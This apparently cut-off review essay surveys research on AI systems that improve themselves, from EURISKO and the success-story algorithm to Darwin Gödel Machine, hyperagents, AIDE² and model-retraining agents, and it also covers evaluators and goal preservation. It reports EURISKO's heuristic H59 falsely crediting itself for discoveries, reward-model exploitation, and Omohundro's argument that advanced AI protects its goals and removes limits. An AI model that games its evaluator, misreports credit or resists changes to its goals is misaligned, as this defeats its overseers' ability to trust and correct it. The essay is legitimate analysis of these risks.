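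Of 263 submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 did not change how the model learns, only things such as the length of training, the step size, or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 changed the measure of error, the source of the correct answers, the update rule or the training data. A language model sorted the submissions. An earlier project, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, also let agents edit everything in a training file. Chi and colleagues cite a controlled comparison in which those edits behaved much like tuning settings and did worse than two standard tuning algorithms.

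The share of submissions that changed how learning works rose from 8% when the models had the least time to reason to 64% at the highest setting. Submissions with such changes averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest, on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. But the stronger systems attempted these changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

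The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and across all systems, 124 of 290 attempts ended up worse than the original algorithm. These figures are from August 2026 and exclude later models. They may also understate how close the agents are to success, because a perfect result often requires something no algorithm could achieve in 12 hours, such as getting a small model to answer every question in a mathematics competition.

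The most successful rewrites were on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The original algorithm used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of new boards. Several agents replaced it with imitation learning. They wrote a solver, used it to find the best moves on many boards, and trained the model to copy them. Their models solved every board in the test. Nobody had told the agents to abandon reinforcement learning, though imitation learning is an old human idea. But the new algorithm works only where a program can already find the right moves, so most later training runs could not benefit from it.

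## What happens when a program edits the code that improves it?

The research agents that Chi and colleagues tested could rewrite almost any part of a training algorithm, but not themselves. Karpathy's autoresearch has the same limitation. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) points out that the autoresearch agent is the same after a run as before.

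Recursive self-improvement requires the agent to become better at improving, and a rising score is not enough to show that. Suppose version 1 of an agent spends $1,000 raising a program's score from 50 to 60, and version 2 spends $1,000 raising it from 60 to 65. Version 2 could still be the better improver, because the second job may be harder. If version 2 instead spends $5,000 and reaches 75, it could be the worse improver despite the larger gain. A direct test is to give both versions the same starting program and budget. If version 2 produces a better program, or an equally good one sooner, the agent has become better at improving. For gains to keep compounding, version 3 then has to beat version 2 on the same kind of test, and so on.

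### EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat's program AM attracted attention by finding concepts in elementary mathematics. It followed 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to investigate and how to vary it. AM eventually ran out of interesting results because it could not find new heuristics for the new subjects it reached. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it had seemed straightforward to add heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore.

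EURISKO, which Lenat described in 1983 as a successor to his program AM, stores heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic can examine, change or replace another. One heuristic was to generalize any method that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a heuristic called H12, which it considered only when several conditions all held, and produced a version that needed only one of them. EURISKO considered the new version much more often, but it was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It kept two of these after trying them out, and so changed, in a small way, how it makes changes.

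EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet had 96 smaller ships with heavy armor and many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank five, leaving it with 81 ships against 15. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held, including one that favored designs just short of an extreme.

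EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled it, but those edits always caused bugs. A new heuristic called H59 caused a different problem. It soon had almost the highest worth the program could assign, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Other heuristics could have edited any ordinary safeguard, so he moved a small part of the code to where the program could not edit it.

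Lenat's explanation for AM's success also explains why EURISKO was much harder to build. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, the programming language he used, so a small change to the code often gives another meaningful idea. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Heuristics could run to more than a page of Lisp, and the same kind of change almost always ruined them. Lenat gradually split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO found some of the new kinds of part itself, about one for every seven heuristics it discovered, but Lenat did much of the redesign by hand.

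A simulation of evolving animals came closest to testing whether EURISKO became better at improving. EURISKO worked out rules for which mutations to combine, such as pairing a weaker defense with a sharper sense of nearby predators. The animals improved quickly with these rules but hardly at all with random mutation. In mathematics, however, EURISKO ran for 500 hours without finding a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM's apparent promise had not been fulfilled, since no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

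### Undoing changes that did not pay

According to a survey by Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues, Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that EURISKO had depended on its user to judge and prune its output. That year he proposed applying evolution to learning procedures as well as to solutions, so that a system generates and tests modified descendants of itself.

A change to a learning procedure is hard to judge because its benefits may appear only much later, after many other changes. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s, therefore keeps a list of the changes still in force. At intervals, it calculates the average reward per hour since each change. The average since the first change must be higher than the average since the program started, and the average since each later change must be higher than the one before it. If these conditions aren't met, the program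 undoes its most recent changes, one at a time, until they are.

Suppose a program earns 100 points in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 200 points in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 150 in the 100 hours after that. Its average is 1.5 points an hour over its whole life, 1.75 since A and 1.5 since B. The program undoes B because the average since B is lower than the average since A. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average.

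The hours include time the program spends looking for changes, so a slow way of learning is less likely to be kept. The rule also credits change A with everything that happens after it, including any good changes it helps the program find. The rule therefore applies equally to changes in behavior and changes in how the program learns, and no person has to judge them. It can still be wrong, because the program would also keep A if the tasks had become easier after the first 100 hours.

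The rule also requires less than recursion does. A program that earned 1 point an hour, then 2, then 2.1 would keep both changes, although the second gain was a tenth of the first. Ren and colleagues say that early self-improving systems were hard to scale because they had to search through low-level code or raw network weights. Language models make this search much smaller because they can propose changes in ordinary language and code.

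### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

STOP, the 2023 program in which an improver uses GPT-4 to rewrite itself, was an early example. It scored each new improver by the quality of the programs that improver produced, which directly measures skill at improving.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, measured this skill indirectly, by testing how well agents program. Their system replaces the proof that a Gödel machine requires with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of Python code around a language model that never changes, and repeats these steps:

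1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Use a fixed procedure to turn the parent's test logs into a proposal for one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that involves changing existing Python programs. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools, such as one that changes a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the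 best.

In a comparison run, the first agent wrote all the changes to later agents. Scores rose but soon leveled off, and the self-modifying version did better. This is good evidence that the later agents were better than the first at making changes. It doesn't show that they were better with the same amount of computing, because an agent that makes several attempts at everything uses more in each round.

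The archive of earlier agents mattered too. When each new agent replaced the one before it, a single bad change made later progress harder. The best agent's line of descent included two dips in score, at rounds 4 and 56, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent. People wrote the archive's rules, and the agents could not change them.

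The best agent's code also worked with language models other than the one used to develop it. With o3-mini, it solved 33% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23% for the original agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer version of the model used in the run, it solved 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original. Switching to the newer model considerably raised the improved agent's score but not that of the original agent, which had solved 20% with the older model. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one developed there, but the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

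These transfer tests measure an agent's skill at programming, which may differ from its skill at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine treats the two as equivalent because modifying an agent is a programming task. A better score on a test of poetry writing, by contrast, would not mean that the agent had become better at rewriting its code.

### Making the improver editable

Hyperagents do not need this assumption because they can edit both their task agent, the part that does the task, and their improver, the part that makes the changes. Zhang and colleagues started with very simple versions of both. The task agent passed on one answer from a language model, and the improver had a short instruction to modify any part of the code.

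On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on writing reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks held back for the final test.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
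|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored 0.0 on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. Hyperagents' advantage over the version adapted by hand may be due to chance, but they clearly did better than the same system with an improver that couldn't change, so editing the improver helped.

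On the robot task, the agents practiced writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

Some hyperagents also added a record of past scores and a memory for their own conclusions. According to one note in this memory, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. According to another, a later correction had gone too far, so the agent was now accepting 94% of papers.

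Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvers had become better at improving. They froze an improver, gave it 50 rounds to develop an agent for a new task, and measured how much the agent's score rose. The task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0.0 for the original improver and 0.620 for improvers from the paper and robot runs, which started with the same task agent. Moving only the evolved task agent to the new task gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver.

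This is the direct test of two improvers, each given the same number of rounds, and the evolved improver won easily. However, the starting agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver could gain a great deal just by correcting the format. The advantage also mostly disappeared in a longer experiment, where the improvers could keep changing themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance.

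Starting from a program that already works well gives a better idea of how much the method adds. Zhang and colleagues gave an evolved improver a grading program that people had designed, and after 200 rounds the program's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Putting an improved agent in charge

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a higher standard for comparison, a machine-learning research agent that their company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing. Their system, AIDE², started with a much simpler agent and tried to outperform the company's own.

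AIDE²'s outer loop rewrites a research agent's code, and its inner loop runs the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks. Each agent gets the same budget for a task, including the cost of its experiments, so it can't score higher by spending more. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best agent so far on data the agent never sees. In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the company's agent scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

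The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it tries improving the best solution with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. Another addition, a rule to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent picked.

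Keeping the highest of many noisy grades tends to exaggerate progress, so results on tasks not used in the selection are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four such benchmarks, and it matched or beat the company's agent on all of them. One benchmark involved improving the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a subject absent from the original tasks. In a separate test of code for graphics processors, they measured how often a speed-up seen in isolation did not carry over when they used the code to train a network. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 32% for the last and 39% for the company's agent, though the test had only 38 cases.

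These are real improvements to a research agent, but they were all written by the company's own agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 throughout the eight days, and not by an improved agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The process was not recursive by the stricter definition, because nothing in the run could improve the agent doing the editing.

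Srikanth and colleagues tested the stricter kind separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent in the same role. Each worked on the same starting agent for 50 steps, and repeated this for a total of three runs. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the company's agent. Grades came close to their final level after about 20 steps with the evolved agent and about 40 with the company's. That would be a large gain in speed if it held up, but they consider three runs each too few to conclude anything. More runs would have been too expensive.

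The near tie has two possible explanations. The evolved agent may have become as good at improving agents as one that people spent two years developing. Or the outer loop may depend so much on the language model that the code around it hardly matters. A third group of runs, with the original simple agent in charge, would have helped distinguish them, because under the second explanation that agent would have done as well.

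### Retraining a model between rounds

None of these agents changed the weights of a language model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had a group of coding agents at Amazon do so by retraining a model called Nemotron for the reasoning competition in which it came eighth. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same copy of training code that people had checked. One ran the code unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance, and each of the others tried a different kind of change to the code or data. Another agent then studied the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

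| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the agents found ways to raise the internal score sharply, mostly by training on the kind of problem where the model looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then revised its instructions for round 4, asking for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, such as giving less weight to overrepresented types of problem. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

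People contributed to that discovery, however, by giving the agent that rewrites the search instructions a set of rules it cannot edit. These rules already required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them, but the agent decided for itself what to try instead.

The system did not clearly become better at making improvements. Leaderboard gains were 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and 0.01 in each of the last two, though later gains are probably harder to make. Separating a change in the system's ability from this increasing difficulty would require rerunning round 4 with the instructions from round 1. The newly trained model also never took over any of the work of running the next round.

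Shi and colleagues first tried a design in which specialized agents built on each other's unfinished work, as a human team would. They think it failed because unmeasured side effects accumulated along with the intended changes. In the version that worked, each round starts from the original code, and only the search instructions and a record of findings carry over. They ran the full campaign only once, so another run might have gone differently.

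### What each system could change

Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that also change their own standard of improvement, and nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe something more limited. The recent systems here were all designed to have a fixed evaluator, but in AIDE² the agent's code could affect the program that graded it. One task's scoring program counted every test case as a failure if any single case crashed, and the final research agent included a legitimate fix for this.

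| System | What it could edit | What stayed fixed | What made the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | concepts, heuristics, the form of heuristics, its control code | a small protected core, added after H59 | its heuristics, with Lenat deleting and rewarding them |
| Success-story algorithm | its behavior and how it makes later changes | the reward and the rule for undoing changes | the program itself |
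| STOP | the improver's code | GPT-4, the tasks and the scoring | the current improver |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's prompts, tools and way of working | the language models, tests, archive rules and procedure for proposing features | an agent from the archive |
| Hyperagents | all of the agent's code, including the improver | the language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | an agent from the archive |
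| AIDE² | the research agent's search method, memory and prompts | the language models, tasks, budgets and rule for accepting rewrites | the company's own agent, except in the ignition test |
| A-Evolve-Training | training code and data within a round, and search instructions between rounds | the starting code, the tests and the rules for revising the instructions | coding agents with no memory of earlier rounds |

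## Does a human-set measure of success cap the system?

Nearly all the recent self-editing systems kept a measure of success that people had chosen. Such a measure may or may not limit how well a system can do. A 100-question test can't guide further improvement once a system answers every question correctly, but the goal of winning at chess can keep rewarding better play until the play is perfect.

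### AlphaZero and the goal of winning

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, and the rules of each game defined what counts as a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the system started from random play, reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program in each.

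For any position, AlphaZero's neural network gives a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program uses both to search ahead, and the search yields improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p)

Training moves AlphaZero's forecast of a game closer to the actual result, and its initial move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. The improved network then makes the next search better. Samuel's checkers program also learned by looking ahead, but it could only reweight features he had listed, while AlphaZero's network learned its own.

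AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. A human champion would have taught it little once it could win every game.

The goal determined what AlphaZero became good at. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. For each game, people had to supply the rules and the program had to train from the start.

### Copying people and pleasing them

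A program can also learn chess by predicting human moves, but then its target includes the players' errors. Suppose 30% of players in a certain position take a pawn and lose because of it. A perfect predictor gives that move a probability of 30%. A predictor that gave it 0% would play better chess but score worse at prediction.

A program trained to imitate people can still outplay them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which favors the most likely moves more strongly than the players did. If grabbing a pawn is a mistake and 70% of players leave it alone, a program that always picks the most likely move never grabs it. The method works like a vote, so it removes mistakes that players make independently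 but keeps those that most players share, and if 70% of players grabbed the pawn, the program would grab it every time.

A system that learns to please human judges has a different limit. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, so the system isn't limited to their own skill at the task. But once they can't tell a good answer from a better one, their ratings no longer favor the better one.

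Training also usually replaces the judges with a reward model, a network that predicts their ratings, because people can't rate millions of answers. Work by Leo Gao and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, shows that when a system optimizes against such a model for too long, true quality rises to a peak and then falls, as the system finds answers that the reward model overrates. Language models used as judges match people's judgments about 80% of the time, but they tend to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers they wrote themselves. Long training against such a judge can therefore make answers longer without making them better.

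### A model that learns only from itself

Zenil and colleagues ask what happens when the target is the model's own output. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities Q, and its successor, with probabilities R, learns to predict that text. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q, R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the text is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q, R) measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor by this measure is therefore an exact copy of the original, so this kind of training doesn't push the successor to surpass it.

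Real successors learn from a limited sample, which makes matters worse. Diversity here means the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the one before, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples, half of it is gone after about 69 generations. An output missing from one sample never comes back. This is a simple case of model collapse, the degeneration of models that train on earlier models' output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that such models lose the rare parts of their original data.

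Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Zenil and colleagues think the experiments conflict mostly because some replaced the old data in every round, which can cause collapse, while others kept it, which can prevent the damage.

They also describe a simple model of how outside data can correct the drift. In each round, a share α of the new model comes from a fixed outside source P:

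new Q = αP + (1 − α) × old Q

Each round multiplies the remaining difference from P by 1 − α. If α is always 0.1, about a tenth of the difference remains after 22 rounds. The share can even shrink toward zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast:

| Outside share in successive rounds | Difference remaining after each round | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 0 |
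| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, … | 1/2 |

The difference disappears if the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first row. When samples are limited, their number must also grow fast enough to keep random error small relative to the correction.

This result narrows Zenil's earlier claim that a loop must degenerate if its share of outside information shrinks to nothing. Zenil and colleagues now call that claim too strong. They also accept that a preference for short programs does not get around the data-processing inequality. They still hold that a system does not improve merely by reproducing its own output.

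Under the mixture formula, the model can at best reach P. If P is human writing, the model ends up writing as people do. Outside data of this sort prevents decay, but to get beyond P the system needs a way to pick better outputs over worse ones.

Zenil and colleagues tested three loops on 48 hidden rules for generating sequences of bits. Each loop began with eight bits of a sequence and added one more in each of 14 rounds. The loop that added its own predictions then predicted the continuation with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than chance. The loop that received true bits from random positions reached 99.0%, and the loop that received the true bit at the position where its prediction was least certain reached 100%. All three loops agreed perfectly with the bits they had accepted, so this agreement could not be used to tell which of them had found the rule.

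The successful loops had more facts about the hidden rule, so their advantage is unsurprising. The experiment is a fair model of learning about the outside world, where a system can't deduce the answer from the information it already has, but a poor model of chess or mathematics, where the answer follows from rules the system can apply. Zenil and colleagues don't count AlphaZero as a closed loop, because the rules of the game determine the winner regardless of the network's predictions.

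### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sounds much more optimistic. He argues that an agent in a closed system can improve vastly beyond its initial data, and can master any ability under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the signal it learns from is informative enough and stays in line with what an outside observer would count as good performance.
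- **Coverage:** its experience stays broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity:** it has enough memory and computing power.

He treats a shortage of capacity as probably temporary. Feedback and coverage are limits in principle, and neither can substitute for the other. For example, even a perfect judge can't help an agent that never tries the better behavior.

He imagines a sealed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains an agent, a proof checker and a collection of statements, and the agent earns a point for each new proof the checker accepts. It also invents lemmas, or intermediate results, and stores them for reuse. Over time it proves more and more of the collection, and eventually it proves the hypothesis.

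Schaul and Zenil and colleagues agree about this case but describe it differently. Schaul calls the system closed because the proof checker is part of it and nothing enters from outside. Zenil and colleagues would not, because they count the checker as an independent test whose verdict the agent's opinions can't affect. Either way, people supplied the checker, and the agent can go on to prove things those people could not.

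Schaul thinks feedback is much harder to supply for language in general. Predicting the next word can't take a system beyond its data. Human ratings come from outside the closed system, and a reward model that replaces them can be wrong in unfamiliar cases. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct an agent's behavior and can't correct errors in the feedback itself. He proposes using many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A further critic would then only have to judge which games are worth playing, which is easier than judging every sentence, though the critic could still be wrong.

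### Producing answers and checking them

Self-improvement is easiest where checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. A system can then generate many answers, keep the ones that pass, and learn from them. Researchers call this difference in skill the generation–verification gap.

A language model can't count on such a gap when it checks itself. According to Chen and colleagues, a study by Jie Huang and others found that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Self-checking works better for explicit requirements, such as whether a poem has 14 lines.

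In the *Mirror Loop* experiment, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and one outside check in the third round restored progress. However, the study mainly measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

People can train a language model by reinforcement when a program can check its answers. The model attempts problems in mathematics or coding, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

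To test whether training lets a model solve new problems, researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has probably made rare successes common without enabling the model to solve new problems.

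Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and questions about images, but the original ("base") models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On another benchmark, the base model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

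When every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary pass-or-fail training teaches the model nothing from that problem. In GRPO, the method that POISE was meant to improve, this happens because no attempt scores above its group's average.

A different reward can get around this. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in training. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed every problem in 128 attempts, and pass-or-fail training didn't improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps went back to pass-or-fail. For another 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then it suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them. Both versions of the training had the same final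 goal, so the way people scored the model's progress had held it back.

Help from a teacher can also extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which the model first studied a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then trained by reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models' score.

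Without such help, training often seems to draw on abilities a model already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic: working forward from the start or backward from the result. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, it picked the right method for each puzzle and got at least 95% correct. Models that had learned only one method leveled off at 50% to 60%, and none of them developed the other method.

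Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the points where a trained model departs from its base model. On 120 competition problems, training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' most likely next words differed. This changed about 4% of the text and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain. The base model could evidently produce most of each solution but went wrong at a few key points. Making it favor its own most likely answers more strongly did not help on these problems, so "sharpening" is too simple a description of what the training did.

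Combining known skills is an intermediate case. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by chaining two others together raised one model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, although it had never trained on chains that long.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that fits both sides of the dispute. They find that reinforcement learning usually changes a model little, so it improves mostly on problems it already handles well. Training on hard problems does enable it to solve new ones, but long training on them makes it worse at easier ones. This loss can hide the gains in a subject the model already handles well, but it is small in an unfamiliar one, like the robot puzzles, where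 the model has few skills to lose.

The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement can sometimes take a model beyond its base model, though it often fails to. Whether it succeeds depends on the problems, the reward and the length of training. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading systems. Even where the base model sets the limit, the system isn't limited to what its designers know, because the base model learned most of what it can do from text they never read.

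### Better evaluators, larger gains

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from the most to the least reliable:

| Evaluator | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | a proof checker | the proof is valid, but of the wrong statement |
| Execution | running a program on tests | the tests miss an error |
| Learned judge | a reward model | a system can learn to exploit its biases |
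| Self-assessment | a model's confidence in its answer | confident mistakes earn high scores |

Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is near the top of this list, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Two examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which run and score every program they propose. Part of the pattern may come from the choice of tasks, since progress is easier to demonstrate in mathematics and coding than in tasks like writing essays.

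A reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. In one study, models trained on coding tasks with real tests as the reward first improved and then got much worse, sometimes giving almost no correct answers, even though the tests weren't faulty. The most reliable evaluators also apply to the fewest tasks; a proof checker, for example, can't determine whether a theorem is interesting.

### Can a system improve its own evaluator?

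Some systems already try to improve their own measures of success. Chen and colleagues describe three examples. In one, research agents rewrite their own grading rubrics. *Self-Trained Verification* trains the checker as well as the model it checks, and in the *Red Queen Gödel Machine*, agents and their evaluators evolve together. Another system, *CoSPlay*, has a model write both programs and their tests. A test may contain the same misunderstanding as its program, so the system uses each to find errors in the other.

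An improved evaluator also needs something to check it against. If an evaluator predicts which of two programs will run faster, anyone can check the prediction by running both. The evaluator can then become far more accurate than the people who built it, and it is still useful because it answers without running either program. An evaluator of informal proofs can improve in the same way if a proof checker can verify some of the proofs.

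For many judgments, the only available standard is human opinion. *SoundnessBench* tests whether language models can tell which research plans are sound, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and the scores that reviewers gave them. All twelve models tested were too optimistic. But a model that matched the scores perfectly would also repeat the reviewers' mistakes. A better standard would be whether the experiments later worked, though finding out could take years.

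A second model may be an unreliable substitute judge. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on predicting simple digit sequences and found that models from the same family tended to make similar errors, with a correlation of 0.47 within families and 0.29 between them. They call the finding exploratory, but it suggests that a judge closely related to the model it grades may miss the same errors.

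They allow a system to change its evaluator, as long as it doesn't at the same time rewrite everything that could show the new evaluator to be wrong. A laboratory can recalibrate a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water, but it learns nothing if it also redefines those two points to match the thermometer.

The choice of goal is harder to test this way. Chen and colleagues point out that their ranking takes the question as given, so a system could have an excellent evaluator and still work on a problem that no longer matters. The system could replace its goal, but it would need a standard for preferring the new one. A Gödel machine uses its old goal for this, so any mistake in the old goal also affects which replacements it accepts.

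## Do limits set on purpose survive self-modification?

A designer may want a self-modifying program to keep its original goal, to stay below some size or level of ability, or to leave part of its own code alone. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for agents that improve themselves on behalf of an owner, includes all three kinds of limit. Each agent has five layers of goals, from a fixed safety constitution down to the current task, and a lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. An agent must ask before adopting a new goal unless the change adds no permissions, can be reversed and meets several other conditions. When idle, it may work on its own performance, but not by changing its safety controls or its approved "capability ceiling".

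Deliberate limits can fail only if the program can remove them. A program that plans ahead will remove them only if that scores well by the standard it uses to choose actions, and most of the theory is about that standard.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

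*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. A more efficient algorithm would help it win more games for the rest of its existence, so the change is very valuable by its own standard. A change of goal would also affect everything it does afterwards, but for the worse. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy the books it had aimed to protect.

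Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. It might also take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. He thought both cases unlikely. In the third, an agent in a conflict adds a taste for costly retaliation to its goals and shows this to its opponents, because doing so may deter attacks and thereby serve its original goals.

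Southan, Ward and Semler object in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. They may be right about rationality, but a designer needs to know how the program will rank its options. The agent makes the choice while it still has the old goal, and a program that ranks every option by its current goal will rank dropping that goal low, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

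### Three ways to value a changed future

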